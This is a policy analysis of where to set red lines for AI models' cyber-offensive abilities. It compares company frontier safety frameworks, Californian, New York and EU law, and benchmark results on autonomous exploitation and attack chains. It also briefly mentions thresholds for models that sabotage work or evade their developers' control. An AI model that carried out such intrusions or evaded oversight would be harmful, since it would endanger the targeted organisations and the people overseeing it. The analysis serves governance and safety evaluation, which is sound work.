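# Is full autonomous exploitation the right red line for cyber-capable AI models?

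## Red lines, attack chains and the difference between autonomy and uplift

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety frameworks. These set out how capable a model may become at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, before the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Several of the limits that companies and scientists have proposed depend on whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or carry out an attack from start to finish, with no human taking part. Critics object that such a limit comes too late, because a model that helps with one difficult step may already make human attackers far more dangerous.

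Two hypothetical models illustrate the disagreement over what a government or developer should restrict first. Model A can run a whole attack alone, but only against weak targets, such as small, unmonitored networks running old software. Model B can do only the hardest step, building a working exploit for well-defended software, but it does this for any skilled team that asks, and the team handles everything else. A rule that restricts models capable of whole attacks without human help covers Model A but not Model B. If the rule also requires that the target be well defended, as some companies' rules do, it covers neither model.

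The closest real match for Model A is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the same work would take people 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model access to it at the start. The best models can now do more than that. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), also from AISI, reports that two OpenAI models took over a better-secured simulated network in every completed run, by routes that the testers had not planted. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

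### The stages of an attack

An attack chain is the series of stages in an operation, from the choice of a target to the final effect. Security specialists often use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's method for testing models on this version. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the tools (weaponization) and gets them to the target, perhaps by email (delivery). The attacker then uses a flaw to run code on the target's machines (exploitation), secures lasting access (installation), sets up a channel for sending orders (command and control) and carries out the attack's purpose, such as stealing files or stopping machines (actions on objectives).

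Exploitation is one stage of the seven, and some attackers barely need it. Someone who tricks an employee into giving up a password can get in without breaking any software. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model entry as possible through either a deceptive message or a software flaw. But every stage that an attack does require has to succeed, so failure at one can stop the whole operation.

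The bottleneck is the stage of an attack that most limits attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues point to vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated deception, whose cost has limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, can take experts months. But the bottleneck depends on the kind of attack. A gang that sends fraudulent emails in bulk doesn't need a zero-day, and Model B would do little for it.

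### From a suspected flaw to an exploit chain

Technical attacks on software have their own shorter sequence, from suspecting a flaw in some code to gaining full control of a system.

| Rung | What the attacker has | What may still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | A reason to think some code is faulty | No outside input may ever reach that code |
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that shows the flaw is real, usually by crashing the program | A crash gives no control over the program |
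| Exploit | A working means of turning the flaw into access or control | A further layer of defence may confine the attacker |
| Exploit chain | Several exploits that together defeat all the layers | Failure at another stage of the attack |

To prove a vulnerability, a researcher must work out which input reaches the faulty code and makes it fail. To build an exploit, the researcher must also understand what that failure lets an attacker change, and then use it to make the program do something the attacker chose. Browsers and operating systems have barriers that contain a program after it fails. One exploit may therefore give an attacker control of only a confined part of the system, which is why attackers combine several.

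*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models could get through an attack by dividing it into 16 checkable achievements. It tested them on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code of web pages, and gave them the official fix for each flaw as a clue. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran code of its own choosing, and it did so on a single flaw in one of the three test set-ups. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, managed this on 18 of the 41 flaws.

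The gap had not closed by November 2026. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested models on programs without their source code. The agent Codex reproduced the target flaw in 88% of tasks, Claude in 85% and Kimi in 64%. Their rates for working exploits were 64 to 79 percentage points lower, and Kimi produced almost none. *ExploitGym* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2026) tested only exploitation, giving each model an input that already triggered the flaw and asking for an exploit. The two strongest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on 157 and 120 of 898 cases.

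A score that counts crashes as successful attacks therefore places a model too high on the ladder. The score may still be a good indicator of the model's value to defenders, who can often start a repair from a proof of vulnerability alone.

### Two meanings of "full autonomous exploitation"

People use "full autonomous exploitation" for two abilities. Autonomous exploitation, in the narrow sense, means finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it without human help. An end-to-end autonomous attack means carrying out the whole attack chain given only a high-level goal.

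A model can have either ability without the other. Model A might complete every stage of an attack on a neglected network using stolen passwords and existing exploits for old flaws, without discovering anything. Model B might find a zero-day and build the exploit, yet be useless at moving through a network or staying hidden. Whether each model crosses the red line depends on which meaning is used. Model B crosses a line at autonomous exploitation if it finds the flaws it exploits, even though people run the rest of the attack, but not if the team has to supply them. Model A crosses a line at end-to-end attack but may fall short of the one at autonomous exploitation. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold covers both abilities, and either is enough to meet it.

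Existing tests match neither definition exactly. *ExploitGym* leaves out finding the flaw. AISI calls the attacks in its simulated networks end-to-end, but they begin once the model has initial network access, so it does not have to choose a victim or get through the outer defences. A completed run is therefore strong evidence that a model can carry out the middle and end of an attack, but weaker evidence that it can carry out the beginning.

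### Uplift, and who receives it

Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes uplift, where the model is a collaborator, from autonomy, where it is the main operator of the attack. When the model helps with only some stages and humans do the rest, as with Model B, it provides component uplift. The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), proposes one that compares a group that has the model with a group that does not.

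Rodriguez and colleagues also separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. How much of each a person gains depends on what they could already do.

A novice lacks most of the skills in the chain, so a model has to help with much of it before the novice becomes a serious threat. A competent operator may be able to run nearly all of an attack but lack one rare skill, such as exploit development. Model B supplies that skill and makes the attack possible. Experts can do every stage themselves, so they mostly gain time, which they can spend on more targets or harder ones.

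The thresholds do not cover these groups evenly. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members' frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones. The Forum accepts that skilled groups may get less immediate value from the tools, but notes that they may be able to do the most harm. The size of the uplift is thus a poor guide to the danger, because a beginner can improve enormously and remain harmless, while a modest gain for an expert team may lead to another serious intrusion.

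### What a threshold does, and what makes it a red line

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers extra testing, safeguards or restrictions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets this level at the point where new or more scalable cyber hazards become feasible in the real world. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes an alternative called a risk threshold, which is a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum rise in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but risk is much harder to estimate than a model's performance on a test.

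Developers gather the evidence from hacking exercises, simulated networks, question sets, expert probing and, less often, trials with people. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single result and concedes that nobody has established which combination is enough. The developer usually sets the threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it, often with tests it keeps private. Anterola and colleagues object that outsiders then have no good way to check the verdict.

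The consequences of crossing a red line range from more testing, through filters and limits on who may use the model, to a halt. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by the evaluation group METR, which found that nine of twelve published policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports deciding on these measures in advance because safeguards against severe cyber risks may take significant resources and time to prepare. A company that waits until a dangerous model exists may have no safeguards ready.

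A red line is stricter than a capability threshold because it is meant to forbid or halt something. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons rather than try to manage their risks. In practice, the term is used more loosely. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* groups red lines and capability thresholds as related concepts. OpenAI's highest cyber level falls between the two, since the company promises to halt further development, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards.

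A threshold that adds monitoring can be set low because a false alarm does little harm, but a ban set at the same level would take useful tools away from defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets its red line for weapons of mass destruction at substantial help to people, but its red line for cyberattacks at autonomous execution.

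### The case for a line at full autonomy, and the case against

Supporters of a red line at full autonomy argue first that it would remove a limit on labour. Skilled operators are scarce, and each can attend to only so many targets. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an autonomous system could work continuously and against many targets at once, and whoever controlled it would not need to recruit skilled staff. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns of autonomous attacks at a scale beyond what human defenders can effectively address. Anthropic offers some evidence from a spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do, but stood out because they used an AI agent to orchestrate the work. Supporters can also argue that their line is clearer to test, because a model either takes over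 the simulated network unaided or fails to. A line at "significant" uplift requires trials with people and then a decision about what counts as significant. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts clarity first among the properties of a good red line, along with obvious unacceptability and universality.

Opponents reply that such a line may be crossed only after the harm has begun. Attackers have no reason to insist on autonomy, because they get most of the benefit if a model does the slow and difficult parts and a person steps in twice in each operation. That model would stay below the line. Rodriguez and colleagues see the main danger in the falling cost of stages that used to be expensive, and costs can fall a long way while humans remain in charge. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the fears of autonomous attack understandable but misplaced, because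 the urgent problem is that existing methods are becoming faster, cheaper and more accessible. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", since attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. This objection succeeds only if the models' help removed a real bottleneck and serious harm followed while humans were still doing part of the work.

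## Where AI companies have set their cyber thresholds

None of the six companies whose rules the Frontier Model Forum compared in early 2026 uses full autonomy as its only cyber threshold. OpenAI and Meta have thresholds for attacks that a model carries out by itself, but a model can also cross a threshold at either company in another way. Amazon, Microsoft and Google base theirs on the help a model gives attackers, and Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. Critics who say the industry is waiting for full autonomy are therefore wrong about most of the rules, but they have a stronger case about OpenAI's highest level, Critical, which a model can reach only by working without human help.

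The table sorts the thresholds by what they measure. It uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for those companies, and the wording that the Forum collected in January 2026 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Forum listed only thresholds on which it saw consensus, so a company may have others.

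| Measures | Threshold | What the model must do | Attacker described | Target described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days, or plan and carry out a novel attack, without human help | None | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |
| Autonomy | Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network automatically | None | A network protected by best practice |
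| Autonomy | Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them | None | Popular, well-secured software |
| Autonomy or uplift | OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them | None | Reasonably hardened targets, or flaws useful in real operations |
| Uplift | Microsoft, Medium | Partly automate separate tasks, short of execution | Low-skilled | None |
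| Uplift | Microsoft, High | Help to create and conduct highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Uplift | Microsoft, Critical | Help to find and exploit major flaws, or enable novel and effective strategies | Low-skilled for the first, well-resourced experts for the second | Hardened targets for the second |
| Uplift | Amazon | Help to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Moderately skilled | None |
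| Uplift, judged by harm | Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | None |
| Outcome | Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | None | People and companies |
| No threshold | Anthropic | – | – | – |

Microsoft's Medium level is the clearest example of a threshold for component uplift. A model reaches it by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets and planning for a low-skilled attacker, who still carries out the simple phishing or impersonation attack. Amazon's threshold covers only finding flaws and building and using exploits, and it assumes an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. A model could cross it even if that attacker still had to choose the victim, move through the network and steal the files.

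Uplift also depends on the baseline, and the companies chose different ones. Amazon counts only help beyond what publicly available research and tools provide. Google compares with a world without generative AI. OpenAI asks whether the harm was possible with the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI. Under Amazon's rule, a model may provide little uplift because a rival has already released one just as good, even if either model makes attackers far more dangerous than they were in 2021.

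Meta's two hacking thresholds come closest to the line that critics have in mind, since both require automation and concern well-protected targets. Meta's example of good protection is a network with every patch installed and a second login step beyond the password. Model A, which can run whole attacks but only on neglected networks, would cross neither threshold. Cyber 2 also depends on how fast defenders find and patch flaws, so as they get faster, a model has to improve to stay above the threshold.

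### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish given only a high-level goal. A model that met only the first condition would still qualify.

Both conditions also require hardened targets. One requires exploits for flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the other requires complete attacks that use new strategies. A model that could break only one well-defended browser, or that needed an expert's advice once per exploit, would meet neither condition as written.

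OpenAI has since described the Critical level more loosely. *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains why OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical, refers to exploits developed "without a person guiding each step". This description would include some models that the framework's own text leaves out, such as one that needs a person to guide two or three steps. The post then quotes the original conditions, which remain the formal test.

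OpenAI set this level because one actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems. It considers attacks that use new zero-days or new ways of controlling hacked machines the most serious, because they are scarce and hard to predict. The same reasoning would apply to an expert team that used a model to produce such an attack. OpenAI's cyber level doesn't cover that case, but its biology level does. In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, whether or not the model can do the work alone.

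OpenAI's High threshold is broader. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The second route leaves every later stage to people.

OpenAI's High threshold can be read broadly or narrowly because the words "including by" introduce its two examples. On the broad reading, these are only examples, and a model that removes a bottleneck by assisting a person also counts. On the narrow reading, they show the limits of what OpenAI had in mind, and the model has to automate something substantial. Model B, which builds exploits for skilled teams, would qualify on either reading if it also found the flaws, but only on the broad reading if the team had to supply them.

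OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) favours the broader reading. In it, the company says a model is High if it can use zero-days to build exploits that break into well-defended systems remotely, or if it can "meaningfully assist" people whose intrusions into companies or industrial sites are complex and hard to detect. The second criterion covers uplift, since people remain in charge when a model only assists. But the post also sets a higher bar than the framework, because it requires systems to be well defended rather than "reasonably hardened" and intrusions to be complex and stealthy. The post doesn't amend the framework, and a developer could cite either text to contest a classification.

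OpenAI published a third version in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It has three tiers for cyber risk. Tier 3 repeats the wording of Critical. Tier 2 repeats most of High but also specifies who the model must help, requiring "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". It is unclear whether a gain for a large criminal group or a state agency would count.

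Tier 1, the lowest, matters most to the dispute over partial help. It includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that lets a campaign last longer. So a model can give real help to people carrying out an attack and still be in Tier 1, as long as the methods are known and the help doesn't remove a bottleneck.

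OpenAI's levels partly reflect the size of the harm it wants to prevent. The Preparedness Framework covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A gang that used a model to do $500 million of damage would cause serious harm but fall short of both thresholds.

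### What High and Critical require

The two levels differ most in when safeguards must be ready. For a High model, OpenAI requires:

- security controls while it develops the model
- safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders
- safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model widely inside the company

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, even if it does not plan to release the model. It must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be adequate.

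The halt can be partial and short. In August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused only those internal uses and development work on the model that did not yet meet stricter controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against misuse and monitoring of the model's actions. The Critical threshold thus sets conditions for going ahead, and a company can release the model once it judges that it has met them.

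In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and would probably update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still applying the April 2025 conditions when it classified Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a revision that will bring together safeguards across training and release.

OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, about seven months before it classed one as Critical. The company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. At OpenAI, the lower threshold brought in safeguards while models still fell short of the company's own definition of full autonomy. This weakens the argument that the whole system triggers too late, though it leaves open whether the safeguards at High were strong enough.

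### The lower level that OpenAI removed

OpenAI's framework once had a level for the kind of help that worries critics. In the first version, a draft from December 2023, the Medium level covered models that made human operators more productive at tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack, measured by the time the operators saved. The High level in that draft required a model to develop exploits or carry out operations without human intervention.

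A Medium rating recorded that a model gave partial help, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped both Low and Medium, explaining that they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". The same revision widened High, the level that requires safeguards, by redefining it in terms of bottlenecks.

Where attackers are concerned, losing the old level may matter less than it first appears, because a model that saves operators enough time to attack many more targets has arguably removed a bottleneck and reached High. The change leaves out models with smaller effects, such as one that shortens a week's work to four days. But the old level gave OpenAI a reason to measure time saved, which the new text doesn't mention.

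### How Google moved from autonomy to uplift

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels. The autonomy level covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. The other covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as attacks on national infrastructure.

Version 2.0, from February 2025, kept the autonomy level but rewrote the uplift level, which a model now crossed if it significantly helped with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. This was the closest any company came to putting a number on component uplift. It also fit Rodriguez and colleagues' concern about falling costs.

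In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google dropped the separate autonomy level and kept a single level, for a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps that level.

The change had two drawbacks. The old autonomy level would have covered Model A because it required only the ability to attack weak targets, and every autonomy threshold now in the table requires more than that. Outsiders could also try to measure the tenfold cost reduction in the old wording. To apply the present wording, Google has to estimate how many severe attacks a model would add and how bad they would be, which is much harder to check.

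Yet the single level also leaves the most room for the critics' argument. It can apply whether the model works alone, helps a beginner or finishes one difficult step for an expert, because each is a possible route to more severe harm. Google describes its critical levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause such harm through the main foreseeable routes, so a company that took component uplift seriously could restrict Model B without changing the rule.

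Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but not severe. Google set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might evade human control. It set none for cyber, but says it may add more as its threat modelling develops. A model that led to many more moderately damaging hacks could therefore stay below all of Google's cyber thresholds. Such a rise in ordinary crime might be the first visible effect of models that give attackers partial help.

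Google also sets alert thresholds as an early warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it and draws up a response plan. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

Google does not have to stop developing a model that crosses the cyber level. Before releasing the model externally, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The rule on safeguards against misuse doesn't apply to internal use or further training. Google also recommends security measures to stop outsiders from stealing the model.

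At both Google and OpenAI, competitors' releases can lead to weaker safeguards even if the threshold stays the same. When Google assesses the remaining risk, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

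### Anthropic's missing threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic gives no specific reason for leaving out cyberattacks in the policy's main text, but it limits the policy to catastrophic risks, which it describes as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It may have judged that hacking alone is unlikely to do that much damage, but it doesn't say so.

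The Forum's January table makes Anthropic's earlier position on cyber look firmer than it was. The table lists an Anthropic threshold that a model would meet if it could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", including by discovering new exploit chains. That wording would cover both sides of the present dispute, since it includes models that help attackers as well as models that automate attacks. But the text came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which named cyber operations as an ability to investigate and did not attach a formal threshold or required safeguards to it.

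Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. A cyber threshold added to the current policy would therefore bind Anthropic less tightly than one in the original would have.

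Cyber risk still falls under other rules. Anthropic points to its usage policy for concerns outside the scaling policy, and to separate compliance documents for laws that define catastrophic risk differently. Its regular risk reports must cover at least the four threats in the policy, so Anthropic can include cyberattacks but doesn't have to. The company also says it can pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Mythos Preview was not publicly available when Lee and Brumley tested it, so a company can evidently hold a model back without a threshold that requires it to. But without a threshold, outsiders can't know beforehand which abilities would lead to that decision.

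### Skilled attackers and the two common thresholds

The Forum finds that companies' cyber thresholds converge on two scenarios. In the first, a model significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks. In the second, a model carries out attacks from start to finish without human intervention. The companies agree less closely than this suggests, because in the Forum's table only OpenAI and Meta clearly describe a complete attack without human intervention. The Forum also gives two versions of the second scenario, and the later one includes models that automate or scale up "portions or the entirety" of an attack. Model B would meet the later version but not the earlier one.

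The terms that would decide a close case have no agreed meaning. The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what makes uplift "significant", and that there is little consensus on best practice in security. Two companies could run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether the targets were hardened.

The bigger difficulty is that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, a gap the Forum itself points out. Model B stays below both common thresholds, the one for helping non-experts because a beginner can't do the rest of the attack, and the one for autonomous attacks because the model doesn't run them. Yet a skilled team that lacks one exploit could use the model to break into a hospital or a power company that would otherwise have kept them out. A developer that relied on these two thresholds alone could release the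 model without extra safeguards.

The Forum says one reason to worry less about expert groups is that they may pay more attention to international norms. That might be true of some government agencies, but it does not describe professional criminals well, and they can also be highly skilled. The Forum also does not say how to weigh a small gain for many novices against a gain that lets a single group mount a large attack, and the answer would affect where a company should look first.

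Some of the rules cover skilled attackers. Google's threshold and OpenAI's High level don't specify a type of attacker, so they don't exclude experts. Microsoft's Critical level explicitly includes a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and execute new strategies against hardened targets. But because the strategies must be new, the level might not apply if an expert team used a model to run familiar attacks on ten times as many victims.

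Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows that a company can write a rule for a model that helps an already highly capable team and doesn't have to work alone. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. The policy describes a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. An equivalent cyber threshold would cover a model that can replace the exploit developer a competent team cannot hire. No company in the table addresses this directly.

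## Where laws and international statements draw the line

Laws passed in California and New York on the most advanced AI models count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The European Union's code for AI developers also counts help that a model gives to human attackers. The best-known international statement by scientists covers only cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously, and it is not binding.

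In a hypothetical case, a skilled criminal team plans and runs an attack itself but uses Model B to build the one exploit it can't produce. The attack destroys $1.5 billion of property. The table applies five texts to this case: *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025); New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; the 2024 Beijing statement from IDAIS, a series of meetings between AI scientists; and the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines.

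| Text | Operative words on cyberattacks | Covers the team's attack? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Probably not | Yes, since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The same | Probably not | Yes, from January 2027 |
| EU code | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing an operation's potential impact | Yes, if large-scale and sophisticated | No, but it is one way to comply with a binding law |
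| IDAIS, Beijing | "autonomously execute cyberattacks" | No | No |
| Global Call, example only | "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" | Unclear | No |

### California's two standards

The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 has two parts. The first concerns the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The second concerns the model's role, which must take one of three forms:

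- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or extortion, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The team's attack meets the first part. The damage is large enough, and the model made a material contribution because the team couldn't have got in without it. But the attack doesn't meet the second part, because people chose the victim, used the exploit and directed everything that followed, and the model stayed under its users' control throughout. If the same people had used a model's expert help to release a biological weapon, the law would have covered that.

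A regulator could try to stretch the cyber clause, since the law defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack". Someone who starts an automated attack and comes back the next day for the stolen files has arguably not supervised it in any meaningful way. That argument might extend the clause to a mostly automated operation, but this team ran its operation itself. The regulator might also point out that the model worked on the exploit for hours with nobody watching, but building an exploit is not yet an attack, and the team was the one to use it.

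The bill's history also counts against a broad reading. In July 2025, the draft covered a model's capacity to "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Those words would have covered the team's attack. By September, lawmakers had removed the reference to assistance and added the condition about human oversight. A second analysis by the committee lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, though it doesn't single out the cyber clause.

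The July draft counted damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but lawmakers narrowed this to a single incident in the final law. If a gang used a model to steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies, the July draft could have treated the thefts as one $2 billion scheme. Under the final law, each theft is probably a separate incident, far below the limit. So the law can fail to cover a model that lets criminals work on a much larger scale, as well as one that gives them a skill they lack.

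There is a reasonable case for treating hacking differently from weapons. Much of the everyday programming help that models give could also help an intruder, so a clause on "assisting" a cyberattack might have covered almost any model that can program. But lawmakers could have applied the "expert-level" test in the same definition to cyberattacks too, which would have left out routine programming help and still covered Model B. The law already excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

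### What the Californian definition changes

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks and disclose what they find. It contains no red line, because it doesn't forbid any model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

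Developers of the largest models must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The duty covers only catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so a company could set a cyber threshold for autonomous attacks alone and still comply. Some companies go further, such as OpenAI, whose governance framework also covers help to human attackers.

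The definition matters most in practice after an attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The team's attack fits none of these descriptions. A developer could therefore discover that its model had supplied the exploit for a $1.5 billion attack and have no duty under this law to report it.

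That gap also makes the rule harder to correct. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Those summaries may contain little about attacks in which people used a model for only one step, although such attacks would be the best evidence that the cyber clause is too narrow. The law also requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but not of the definition of "catastrophic risk". Lawmakers would have to act on their own initiative to change it.

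### New York's matching clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Its cyber and weapons clauses match California's, according to the text quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's definition therefore also covers expert help with a biological weapon but not the criminal team's attack.

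New York arrived at this wording differently from California, whose lawmakers considered a clause on assistance and dropped it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the earlier version of New York's law already covered two kinds of conduct, one related to weapons and the other autonomous. The amendment kept these general categories but adopted California's language, replacing one autonomy condition with another.

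The New York law is stricter in other respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Starting in 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes any updates to the law it recommends. Unlike California's review, this report could cover the cyber clause. But the incident reports the office relies on will have the same gap unless developers volunteer more than the law requires.

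### The European Union's broader category

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and the Safety & Security Chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The chapter lists four risks that every company following the code must examine. One is cyber offence, defined as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.

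The category explicitly includes lowering the barriers for attackers and significantly increasing the impact an operation could achieve. The team's attack fits better under impact, because its members were already skilled and the model extended what they could do. The category therefore covers help to experts as well as beginners, whereas most company frameworks concentrate on beginners. Its examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, each of which is only part of an attack.

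The EU's code also describes cyber offence risks in almost the same words as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with no separate test of autonomy for either. Human oversight appears elsewhere in the code, in a long list of factors that can make a model riskier. The list also includes the tools the model can use, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and how many malicious actors might want to misuse it. A more autonomous model may get a worse assessment, but a company can't ignore the help a model gives attackers just because people remain in charge.

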